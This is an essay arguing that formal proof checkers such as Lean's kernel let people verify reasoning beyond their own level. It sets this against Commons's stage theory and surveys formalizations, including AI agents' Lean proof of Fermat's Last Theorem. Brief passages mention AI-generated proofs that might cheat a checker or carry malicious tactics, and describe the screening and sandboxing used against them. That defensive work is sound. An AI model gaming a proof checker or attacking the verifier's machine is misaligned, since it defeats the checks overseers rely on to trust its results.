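# Machine-checked proof and the claim that advanced reasoning cannot be broken into checkable steps

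## The claim that higher-stage reasoning cannot be checked step by step

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a fixed symbolic language, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. People write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, which also checks them. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The software mechanically compares each step with a short list of permitted moves, and the result doesn't depend on what the argument is about or why its author chose that route.

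Some theories in developmental psychology describe reasoning as a series of stages, each of which organizes the operations of the stage below. It is easy to infer from them that a person at a lower stage cannot judge reasoning from a higher one, even when someone breaks it into steps. If that were right, people would have little hope of checking the work of an AI system that reasons better than they do. Proof assistants look like a counterexample, since they accept or reject arguments that took mathematicians years to find, without understanding them. How good a counterexample they are, and for how much of reasoning, needs more discussion.

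### Terms and a little history

Every formal proof proves a particular sentence, called its statement. "There are infinitely many primes" might be formalized as "for every number n there is a prime p greater than n". The distinction between statement and proof matters because a flawless proof can support a statement that does not mean what its author intended. Proofs start from axioms, which are sentences that the system accepts without proof.

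A proof assistant may search for proofs, suggest steps or fill in tedious ones, but only one small component, the kernel, determines whether a proof passes. Programmers also use proof assistants to prove statements about software. These statements involve a specification, which formally describes what a program must do. For a sorting program, the specification might be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order.

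The idea of breaking reasoning into checkable steps is much older than the computer. In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a universal symbolic language in which people would settle their disputes by calculating. In 1879, Gottlob Frege published the first logical language precise enough for serious mathematics. Its rules depend only on a formula's shape, not its subject. In the 1920s, David Hilbert proposed expressing all of mathematics in such a language and proving that it could never produce a contradiction.

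### The Model of Hierarchical Complexity

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose work underlies most later stage theories, traced the development of children's thinking up to formal operations, the stage that adolescents reach. The Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which Michael Lamport Commons of Harvard Medical School and co-workers have developed since the 1980s, adds adult stages and defines the stages mathematically. Commons grades tasks rather than thinking itself, and a person's stage is the highest order of task that the person completes successfully.

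*Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (Commons, 2007) lists orders of hierarchical complexity from 0 to 14. Simple arithmetic is at order 7, long division at order 8, and algebra with one unknown at order 10. At order 12 people compare whole systems and name their properties, such as consistency and completeness, and at order 14 they create new fields by crossing existing paradigms. One action is higher than another if it is defined in terms of actions at the next lower order, organizes and transforms them, and does so in a new and non-arbitrary way that "cannot be accomplished by those lower-order actions alone".

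Commons's example is 3 × (4 + 1). A child may be able to add and multiply but still be unable to solve this problem, because the two operations must be done in the right order. Adding first gives the correct answer, 15, while multiplying 3 by 4 first and then adding 1 gives 13. The order does not matter in 3 + 4 + 1, where the additions always give 8.

Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, turned the contrast into axioms. Write h(a) for the order of an action a, and a ∘ b for the action that combines a and b. Then:

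- if the sequence of a and b makes no difference, h(a ∘ b) = max(h(a), h(b));
- if a and b have the same order and their sequence does matter, h(a ∘ b) = h(a) + 1.

Under the first rule, a column of a thousand additions is longer than a single addition but ranks no higher. Commons and Miller (1998), in *A Quantitative Behavior-Analytic Theory of Development*, call this length "horizontal complexity", measure it in yes-or-no questions, and treat it as independent of vertical, or hierarchical, complexity.

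The model has some support as an account of what people can do unaided. Commons and Miller gave adults and schoolchildren a series of problems about balancing a beam, and a problem's difficulty correlated with its order at 0.92. A second series, about laundry, gave almost the same correlation. People who performed at lower orders rarely or never succeeded at higher ones. Commons and colleagues later reported gaps in difficulty between the orders, with no overlap between the items of one order and those of the next. The scale's developers ran these tests themselves, so the results call for some caution, but the argument that follows does not depend on disputing them.

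Commons and colleagues derive from their axioms that a higher-order action cannot equal any lower-order action, a property they call non-reducibility. They support it with set theory, where the set {a, b} is different from a and from b. This is true, but it does not rule out checking a higher-order action step by step, since a cook can check each step of a recipe even though the recipe is not identical to any of them.

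### From performing to judging

Commons and his co-authors write about performing tasks. To reach a conclusion about judging someone else's performance, the argument needs premises that they do not supply. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. Higher-stage reasoning coordinates lower-stage operations in a new way.
2. A judge at a lower stage cannot grasp that coordination.
3. Checking a piece of reasoning requires grasping what coordinates it.

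Therefore a lower-stage judge cannot check higher-stage reasoning, even in pieces.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the words "even in pieces" are more defensible than they may appear. In the faulty solution to Commons's sum, a judge who can only add and multiply would find both "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 + 1 = 13" correct. The answer is still wrong because the mistake lies in how the pieces fit together, which this judge cannot see.

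Similar arguments appear in writing about AI, though they usually concern an ability other than checking. A post on the forum LessWrong, *third order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, describes a level of thought above human metacognition (thinking about thinking) that humans could not reconcile with their own. It proposes prediction as the measure: the higher mind forecasts what the lower one will do, including its individual thoughts, with an accuracy that nobody at the lower level can match. Such a mind might be impossible for humans to predict and still produce a proof that an ordinary laptop could check. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), raises a more practical worry, that the overall action of a large AI system "evades a description we can fully understand". This worry is about the reasoner, whereas a proof assistant checks only the written proof.

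Premise 1 comes directly from the model. For premise 2, the closest evidence concerns morality, where Lawrence Kohlberg proposed a sequence of stages like Piaget's. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students a set of moral dilemmas, including one about Heinz, who could save a life by stealing a drug. Each dilemma came with nine short justifications typical of Kohlberg's stages 1 to 5 and the steps between them. The students ranked these from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the action. On average, the university students clearly reproduced Kohlberg's order up to stage 4, and the high school students up to stage 3. Above those stages, the average rankings differed little. The youngest group sorted the higher-stage statements more or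 less at random.

People seem to discriminate well among arguments below their own level and poorly among arguments above it. This pattern holds for groups, but individuals varied a great deal, and only 2 of the 749 students gave the same ranking on all three sets of statements. Boom and colleagues also concede that their evidence for the order of the highest stages is weak and that political outlook might explain part of the difference there. They report that in earlier experiments people could accurately paraphrase reasoning at most one stage above their own, yet tended to prefer higher-stage reasoning to lower. Those two findings would be odd together if judging well and understanding well were a single ability.

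The students judged short justifications as wholes, by how wise they sounded. They were never given an argument broken into small steps with the rule for each step written beside it. Their judgments give premise 2 some support, at least for moral argument, but are not evidence for or against premise 3.

### Producing, checking and understanding

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating producing, checking, and understanding reasoning as a single ability. Checking reasoning means establishing that each step is allowed and that the steps lead to the conclusion. Understanding it is harder to define, but includes seeing why the steps are arranged as they are, restating the idea in other words, and knowing what to change when the problem changes.

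Stage theorists themselves distinguish producing an idea from following it with help. Commons and Miller include a table of how support changes the measured complexity of a task. Telling people each step lowers it by two orders, and physically moving them through the steps lowers it by three. Having to find the problem raises it by one order, having to find the question raises it by two, and discovering a phenomenon nobody has described raises it by three. By these figures, discovering an idea is six orders more complex than being physically led through it. Commons and Miller use this to explain how discoveries can spread, since people with enough support can do things they would never have discovered alone.

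Such guidance is of limited use for checking. A pupil who can follow instructions will also follow wrong ones, so carrying out a procedure under guidance is not the same as checking it. Guidance also lowers the order a task requires by only a limited amount. Two orders of help would bring an order-10 task within reach of someone at order 8, but would not be enough for a judge seven orders below the reasoning.

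Formal proof goes further, because it separates checking from understanding, and premise 3 denies that anyone can do that. Here is the sum again, with every step written out:

- 3 × (4 + 1) = (3 × 4) + (3 × 1), by the rule x × (y + z) = (x × y) + (x × z)
- (3 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 12 + 3, by the multiplication table
- 12 + 3 = 15, by the addition table

A clerk who knows no arithmetic could check the three lines using a card that shows the rule and the two tables. For the first line, the clerk puts 3 for x, 4 for y and 1 for z in the rule and compares the result with the page, symbol by symbol. For the other two lines, the clerk looks up the values in the tables. Given the faulty version, in which 3 × (4 + 1) becomes (3 × 4) + 1, the clerk would reject that step because nothing on the card permits it.

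The judge who knew how to add and multiply saw two correct calculations but had to supply the connection between them, and so missed this mistake. The clerk, who knows less, catches it because a formal proof includes that connection as another step with its own rule, which the clerk checks like any other. Coordination is still needed, but whoever wrote the proof has done it and written it down, so the judge does not have to repeat it.

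Commons and Miller place applying the distributive law to particular numbers at order 8 of Commons's scale, and the general law, written with letters, at order 10. Their entry for order 0 is simple machine arithmetic on 0s and 1s, and Commons and colleagues give a computer running a written program as another example of that order. None of them discusses proof checkers, but by their classification a proof checker's kernel belongs at order 0, below an infant reaching for a toy. One of Commons and Miller's order-12 examples is the structural match between propositional logic and elementary set theory, and facts of that sort are routine for a proof assistant to check. If the classification is right, a program at order 0 can check results at order 12.

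Commons and Miller's other measure, horizontal complexity, helps to explain how a judge can check reasoning above its own stage. They accept that any computer program can be reduced to a flat series of yes-or-no questions, which makes its complexity entirely horizontal. A formal proof similarly turns higher-stage reasoning into a long series of simple steps. The judge only has to answer a very large number of easy questions, which a computer can do.

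A defender of premise 3 could reply that the person who wrote the card does the judging, not the clerk. On this view, someone at the higher stage had to see that the distributive law is true before it went on the card. Commons and colleagues make a similar point about computers, saying that an order-0 machine acts exactly as its programmer wrote, with no flexibility.

This is correct, and it changes what a human overseer has to do, but it does not restore Premise 3. The overseer needs good reason to trust the rules, the axioms and the program that applies them. Establishing that trust takes a fixed amount of work, done before any particular proof arrives, and the work does not grow when a proof uses an idea the overseer could never have had. Premise 3 is false for formal proofs because the overseer does not also need to grasp the coordination in each new argument.

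The reply is more convincing for reasoning that has not yet taken this form. Much of what Commons places at orders 13 and 14 consists of making new paradigms and fields, which involves deciding what the terms should be and which questions are worth asking. An author can add new definitions to a formal system, and the kernel will check everything derived from them, but it cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant. Premise 3 may still hold for that judgment, and for arguments in subjects where people have never agreed on definitions.

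## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean's kernel works much like the clerk with the card. It checks very small steps, and a serious proof has so many of them that nobody would want to write them all by hand. Most of Lean is therefore software that helps people and AI systems produce them.

### From typed text to a proof term

A proof starts as text in a file. Lean's parser turns the characters into a tree, and the elaborator, a much larger program, translates the tree into a simple core language and fills in whatever the author left out. The result is a single expression, called the proof term, that contains the whole argument. The kernel receives the proof term and the statement, and accepts or rejects the proof. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the kernel can be very small because the core language is much simpler than the one people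 type.

Take the fact that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In symbols this is p ∧ q → q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". A Lean user could prove it like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and its statement (Prop is Lean's word for a proposition). The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building the proof. `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h. `constructor` splits the goal, q ∧ p, into two smaller goals, q and p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

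The elaborator runs the tactics and produces a proof term. In slightly simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The elaborated proof no longer contains tactics. `And.right` and `And.left` extract the two halves of an "and" statement, and `And.intro` joins two proofs into a new one. The elaborator has also inserted several p's and q's that the author didn't type, to specify which propositions each part concerns.

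*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from a cryptography course at MIT, proves the same fact in three styles and gets the same proof term each time. Other tactics do far more than these. A single call to `simp`, which simplifies expressions, starts an automatic search for a proof, and an AI system can write thousands of lines of tactics. However long or clumsy the search, the kernel checks only the term it produces.

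### Why only the kernel has to be right

The kernel checks the whole term itself, so a mistake in a tactic can't get a bad proof accepted, though it can waste the author's time by producing a bad term or none. Users can therefore write their own tactics without anyone having to trust those tactics.

Aesop is a Lean tool that searches for proofs automatically. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, Aesop's developers built part of it around a data type that Lean's logic forbids. They marked the definition as unsafe, which lets Lean run it as a program but keeps it out of proofs. The proofs Aesop finds are still ordinary terms that the kernel can check.

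Omitting this last check can let errors through. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small proof assistant for teaching, describes a 2026 audit of a sister program, Lambda Lab. Four defects together had let Lambda Lab report a proof of Peirce's law when it had none. The program had relied on its tactic software to report whether the proof was finished. The developers added an independent final check to Lambda Lab and gave Peano Lab one from the start. Peano Lab's 234-line checker compares each finished proof with the formula the user originally entered, which the program stores separately in case a faulty tactic alters the goal.

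Freer and Subramanian count about 8,000 lines in Lean's kernel. Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed definitions and theorems, has 2.5 million lines, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the proofs in that library or the people who wrote them.

The trusted base includes more than the kernel. The kernel's rules have to be sound, and it runs on an operating system and a processor, either of which could fail. The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel cannot check that the translated statement is what the author meant. If it isn't, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

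### Propositions as types

To a programmer, the kernel is a type checker. A type is a kind of thing. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that takes a number and returns a piece of text has the type Nat → String. Bertrand Russell introduced types in 1903, after finding a contradiction in the idea of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that type theory makes forming such a set a syntax error. Programmers later used types to catch everyday mistakes, such as dividing a number by a name.

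The most important rule is the one for application:

> If f has type A → B and a has type A, then f a has type B.

If f turns numbers into text, then f 3 is a piece of text. Applying f to the word "hello" is an error, and a type checker can detect it without running f or using any information about f's purpose.

Lean treats every proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. So h : p means that h is a proof of p, just as 3 : Nat means that 3 is a natural number. A false proposition is a type with no members. A proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

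If A and B in the application rule are propositions p and q, the rule is modus ponens. Given a proof f of "p implies q" and a proof a of p, it produces f a, which is a proof of q. "For every" works in the same way. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that this number has it, so applying the function to 7 gives a proof for 7. One rule in the kernel therefore covers using functions, drawing conclusions from implications and applying general laws to particular cases.

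This correspondence between logic and programming is called the Curry–Howard isomorphism, after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard. People can use it without believing that propositions really are types. Lean's tutorial chapter *Propositions and Proofs* also presents it as "a simple coding trick", in which the rules for functions happen to keep track of which propositions are true. On either view, the proof assistant checks a proof by working out the type of the proof term and seeing whether it matches the statement.

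### The kernel's check of a small proof

The kernel checks every application f a in the same way. It works out the type of f and confirms that f is a function. It then works out the type of a and compares it with the type of input that f takes. If the two agree, f a has f's output type; otherwise, the kernel rejects the proof.

For `and_swap`, the kernel also has to look up the three library items that the proof term mentions. Each has a type that holds for any propositions a and b:

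- `And.intro` has type a → b → a ∧ b. It takes a proof of a, then a proof of b, and returns a proof of both.
- `And.left` has type a ∧ b → a.
- `And.right` has type a ∧ b → b.

The kernel first takes p and q as arbitrary propositions. It confirms that p ∧ q is also a proposition and takes h as an arbitrary proof of it. It then checks the rest of the term.

| Step | Part of the term | What the kernel compares | Resulting type |
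|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `And.intro q p` | The function needs two propositions, and q and p are propositions | q → p → q ∧ p |
| 2 | `And.right p q` | The function needs two propositions, and p and q are propositions | p ∧ q → q |
| 3 | `And.right p q h` | The function needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h has type p ∧ q | q |
| 4 | `And.intro q p` applied to the result of step 3 | The function needs a proof of q, and step 3 gave type q | p → q ∧ p |
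| 5 | `And.left p q` | The function needs two propositions, and p and q are propositions | p ∧ q → p |
| 6 | `And.left p q h` | The function needs a proof of p ∧ q, and h has type p ∧ q | p |
| 7 | The function from step 4 applied to the result of step 6 | The function needs a proof of p, and step 6 gave type p | q ∧ p |

So, given h, the term produces a proof of q ∧ p. Since h was an arbitrary proof of p ∧ q, the function that takes h as input has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. Since p and q were arbitrary too, this holds for all propositions p and q. The kernel compares the type with the statement in the first line. They match, so it accepts the theorem and stores it for later proofs to use.

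Suppose the author had put `And.left` first, forgetting to swap the halves. In step 4 the function would need a proof of q and get a proof of p. The kernel treats p and q as variables with different identifiers, so the comparison would fail. The author could get past step 4 by also changing `And.intro q p` to `And.intro p q`. As in Commons's sum, each part would then be correct but the whole would be wrong, because the finished term would have type p ∧ q → p ∧ q and would fail the last comparison, with the statement.

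### Calculation and induction

In that proof, all the types matched symbol for symbol. Often two expressions look different but turn out to be the same after some calculation, and the kernel does that calculation itself.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is an example. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a function succ, which gives the next number, so 2 is succ (succ 0). It defines addition with two equations:

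- n + 0 = n
- n + succ m = succ (n + m)

The proof term for 2 + 2 = 4 is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves any statement of the form a = a. The kernel checks whether 2 + 2 = 4 has that form. It applies the second equation twice, turning 2 + 2 into succ (2 + 1) and then into succ (succ (2 + 0)). It then applies the first equation to get succ (succ 2), which is 4. The two sides are now identical, so the kernel accepts the proof.

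None of those intermediate steps appears in the proof term, so even a very short term can take the kernel a lot of computation to check. Counting up by ones would be far too slow for large numbers, so the kernel uses a fast routine for ordinary arithmetic, which becomes part of the trusted base. According to Lean's manual, someone could also construct a term that the kernel never finishes checking, but this would not make the kernel accept a false statement.

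Proving that 0 + n = n for every n requires induction, even though n + 0 = n is the first equation in the definition of addition. Addition is calculated by taking apart the second number, and in 0 + n that number is unknown, so the calculation cannot start. A proof by induction shows that the claim holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for the next number.

Lean generates its induction rule automatically from the definition of the natural numbers. For any property P, the rule has this type:

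> P(0) → (for every k, P(k) → P(succ k)) → for every n, P(n)

This is a function type, so the kernel handles induction with the same application routine as before. Here P(n) is the claim that 0 + n = n, and the proof term supplies two inputs.

The first input must be a proof of P(0), which is the statement 0 + 0 = 0. The author supplies `rfl`, and the kernel accepts this proof after calculating that 0 + 0 is 0.

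The second input must be a function that takes any number k and a proof that 0 + k = k, and returns a proof that 0 + succ k = succ k. The author supplies a function that applies succ to both sides of the given equation, which yields a proof that succ (0 + k) = succ k. The left-hand side differs from the required one, so the kernel uses the second equation for addition to turn 0 + succ k into succ (0 + k), and the two equations then match. Both inputs have the required form, so the output is a proof that 0 + n = n for every n.

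The theorem covers infinitely many numbers, and the kernel accepted it after a few comparisons. Students often find induction hard because they have to see how a single step carries the claim from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. The induction rule already contains this idea, so the kernel only has to check that the rule's two inputs have the right types.

### Lean's three axioms

None of the proofs above needs an axiom, but most of the mathematics in Lean does. Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, lists three that are part of ordinary mathematical practice:

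- `propext`, or propositional extensionality: (a ↔ b) → a = b. If two propositions imply each other, they are equal. Since p ∧ q and q ∧ p imply each other, a user can replace one with the other anywhere inside a longer formula.
- `Quot.sound`, the soundness of quotients: r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b. If a relation r links a and b, then a and b become equal when one groups things by r. Freer and Subramanian's example is the integers, which mathematicians can build from pairs of natural numbers by letting (a, b) stand for a − b. The pairs (5, 3) and (4, 2) both stand for 2, and this axiom makes them the same integer.
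- `Classical.choice`: Nonempty α → α. Given a proof that a type α has at least one element, this axiom supplies an element without specifying which.

Of the three axioms, choice is the most open to objection, because it produces an object from the mere fact that one exists. If a definition uses choice to produce data, Lean requires the author to label the definition noncomputable, since choice gives no procedure for finding the object. Together the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, which says that every proposition is either true or false. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* attributes the argument to Diaconescu's theorem.

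The kernel checks only that an axiom is a well-formed sentence, and then lets proofs use it. Anyone can add the axiom `False` and then prove that 2 = 5. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, because 2 = 5 does follow from `False`. Acceptance means that the statement follows from the axioms used, so a user needs to know which ones they were.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those that entered through earlier theorems. For `and_swap`, the list is empty. For a typical theorem of advanced mathematics, it contains some or all of the three above. Any other name needs a closer look. `sorryAx` means that somebody left a gap, since authors can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. According to Lean's current guide to validating proofs, a name containing `_native` means that the proof relied on compiled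 code for a calculation, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Any remaining name is an axiom that somebody added.

The command reveals problems that the editor does not show. Lean's editor puts a double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof has a gap.

### Two ways of protecting the kernel

Lean's approach goes back to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in the late 1960s. Automath users wrote full proofs in a formal language, and a program checked them. This work led to the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, independent program can check, however complicated the software that found them is.

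The British computer scientist Robin Milner took a different approach in the 1970s with a system named LCF, for Logic for Computable Functions. An early version stored whole proofs, which quickly filled the computer's memory. In the later design, a theorem is a special kind of value in a program, and only a few trusted functions can create one. One of these functions takes the theorems "p → q" and "p", checks that they fit together and returns the theorem "q". Other code can call the trusted functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. To prove p ∧ q → q ∧ p, a tactic would call one function to assume p ∧ q, two to extract the halves, one to join them in the new order and one to turn the assumption into the "if" part of the result. The program can then discard the steps, because the theorem could not exist unless each of them was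 legitimate. Isabelle and HOL Light, two widely used proof assistants, descend from this design.

Both designs confine trust to a small core, which is the set of trusted functions in LCF and the checker in Lean. Either will accept false theorems if its core is wrong. To recheck an LCF theorem, a second person normally has to run the proof again in the same system, although some later systems can also record proofs for export. With Lean, that person can export the proof term and give it to a checker that other people wrote in another programming language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one such checker, which rechecked all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's own kernel. Lean now ships with several kernels, including two with their own correctness proofs.

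Stored proofs are also safer to check when the author might be hostile. Running somebody's tactics means running their code, and Lean's guide warns that a malicious author could use this to take over the user's computer, after which no check on that computer can be trusted. The guide recommends the same caution for unreviewed AI-generated proofs. If any tactics are first run in a sealed-off environment, the recipient can export the proof term, which is just data, and verify it with a checker they choose, without running any of the author's code outside that environment.

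### Why the checker need not be persuaded

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue with the title "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The two discuss an argument based on Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Therefore the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

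The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this once Achilles writes it down as another premise, C, but still does not accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as D. They keep adding premises until Achilles's notebook fills up, and never reach Z.

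The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is different from a premise. Adding premises never produces the conclusion unless somebody applies a rule to draw it.

The same regress is possible in Lean, but it stops at the kernel's application rule. Suppose that f is a proof of p → q and a is a proof of p. A Tortoise might refuse to accept q until somebody proves that p → q and p together imply q, which is the simple theorem (p → q) → p → q. But to get q from this theorem, the kernel has to apply it to f and then apply the result to a. Both steps use the application rule, which the theorem was supposed to justify.

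The kernel never gets into this loop because the application rule is part of its program, not one of its theorems. When the kernel encounters f a, it compares two types and returns a third, without first checking a justification for the rule.

Unlike the clerk, the Tortoise understands Achilles's argument and restates each new premise accurately, but he still does not draw the conclusion. The kernel derives the conclusion without understanding the argument.

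An overseer who reads that the kernel has accepted a proof and concludes that the theorem is true is also making an inference. More evidence, such as a second checker or a proof that the kernel is correct, can support this inference, but the overseer must still draw the conclusion, however much evidence there is. Someone who insisted on a machine-checked proof for this last step would need another machine to check that proof, and would face the same regress as Achilles.

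### What the kernel has no information about

The kernel has no access to what the symbols refer to. It uses names such as `And` only to look things up, so if somebody renamed `And` to `Zebra` throughout the library, every proof would still pass. It doesn't use variable names even for that, because it identifies h by its position in the proof term and keeps the letter only to display the proof to people.

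Axioms don't necessarily settle what the symbols refer to either. Peano Lab uses the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic, which are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They are also true of other structures, which contain all the ordinary numbers followed by infinitely many extra elements. According to Peano Lab's documentation, a proof that passes its checker does not show that the ordinary numbers are all the axioms describe. People who read the theorem take it to be about the ordinary numbers, but the checker does not represent that interpretation.

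The kernel also has no record of why the author chose a particular route, because the proof term lists the lemmas (the smaller theorems used along the way) without giving reasons for them. One could prove p ∧ q → q ∧ p by swapping the halves three times instead of once, and the kernel would accept that too. Any mathematician would notice the pointless detour, but the kernel would count the two proofs as equal, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Lean's designers did this deliberately, since later theorems depend only on an earlier one having a proof.

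The kernel checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is important, so its output is the same for 2 + 2 = 4 as for a theorem that took centuries to prove. A rejection is even less informative, since it shows only that the submitted term does not prove the statement. The statement may be false, or an otherwise good proof may contain a small mistake, and the rejection does not show which.

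## How far mathematics has been reduced to checked steps

The proofs in the last section were a few lines long. If advanced reasoning could not be broken into checkable steps, attempts to formalize harder mathematics should fail at some level of difficulty, however much work people put in. Mathematicians have now tried to formalize some of their hardest arguments. This took years by hand, and in 2026 AI systems began to do it in days.

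### Proofs that referees could not finish checking

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a finite list of configurations, too many to check by hand, and checked them all by computer. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, recalls the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's objection that this let an empirical element into mathematics. Readers had to trust that a program written for this one theorem had worked. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, as Rocq was then called, and Coq's kernel checked the whole proof. Readers still had to trust the kernel, but it was a small, general program already used for many other theorems.

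The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and were reportedly "99% certain", but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. Hales had already started a project to formalize the entire proof, and completed it in 2014. He estimates that the formalization took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines.

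In both cases the doubts were mostly about large computations. A stage theorist could fairly call these proofs long rather than deep, which fits what Commons calls horizontal complexity. The odd-order theorem is a better test because its proof, published by Walter Feit and John Thompson in 1963, is 255 pages of conceptual argument and needs no computer. The theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built up from simple commutative pieces. The classification of finite simple groups depends on this theorem. The original proof of the classification runs through hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 further pages to close. A team led by Gonthier finished formalizing the odd-order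 theorem in Coq in 2012, after six years. A decade later, Lean users formalized a theorem that its author, Peter Scholze, had been unsure of.

These successes are meaningful because formalization can also fail. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long paper claiming to settle a well-known open problem by proving that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer for a number theory journal suspected a gap but could not say where it was. Such papers nearly always contain a mistake, and the reviewer declined to search for it, suggesting instead that Fukui formalize the argument in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean, and spent months formalizing the proof with AI coding agents. Lean accepted one reduction after another. Formalizing the last step required stating one claim separately, which made it obvious that the paper had not proved that claim.

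Expert readers miss such gaps too. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. According to Fukui, the error went unnoticed because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

### AI systems take over the work

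Until recently, people had to write formal proofs themselves. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used it on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common as numbers get larger. According to Hales, people still had to step in whenever the AI got stuck.

In March 2026 Math Inc. announced an autoformalization of the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, about a week after completing the one in 8 dimensions. It follows a proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators. Mathematicians had already accepted that proof, so the formalization tested whether an AI system could turn research of this kind into steps that a proof assistant's kernel could check. The first version had about 500,000 lines, as many as the Kepler proof, and later pruning reduced it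 to about 200,000.

Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job to formalize because its proof relies on thousands of pages of research. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. By 2026 hardly anybody doubted the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London put the odds that the proof was correct at 99.9 percent. He had been leading an effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million.

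On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of copies of its AI, Claude, had produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. The run produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). That would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable public model, although Anthropic's costs were presumably lower.

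In the first attempt, which failed, the agents made progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. The same models succeeded after Anthropic gave them better software for working together, including a shared graph of theorem statements that helped each agent see what to prove next. Human guidance consisted of remarks such as "Push Mazur to be done soon." Coordinating the parts of a very large argument was therefore difficult for the agents writing the proof, as a stage theorist would expect, but the kernel could check what they wrote without anything like the shared graph.

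Buzzard compiled the code on a 96-core machine, which took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib. To look for cheating, Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, few enough to read, and they defined a harmless convenience tactic.

### The Riemann hypothesis

All of these projects started from an argument that people had already written down. No such argument existed for the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on a single line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

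Many mathematicians expected that AI would not solve the problem for a long time. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Skilled forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026.

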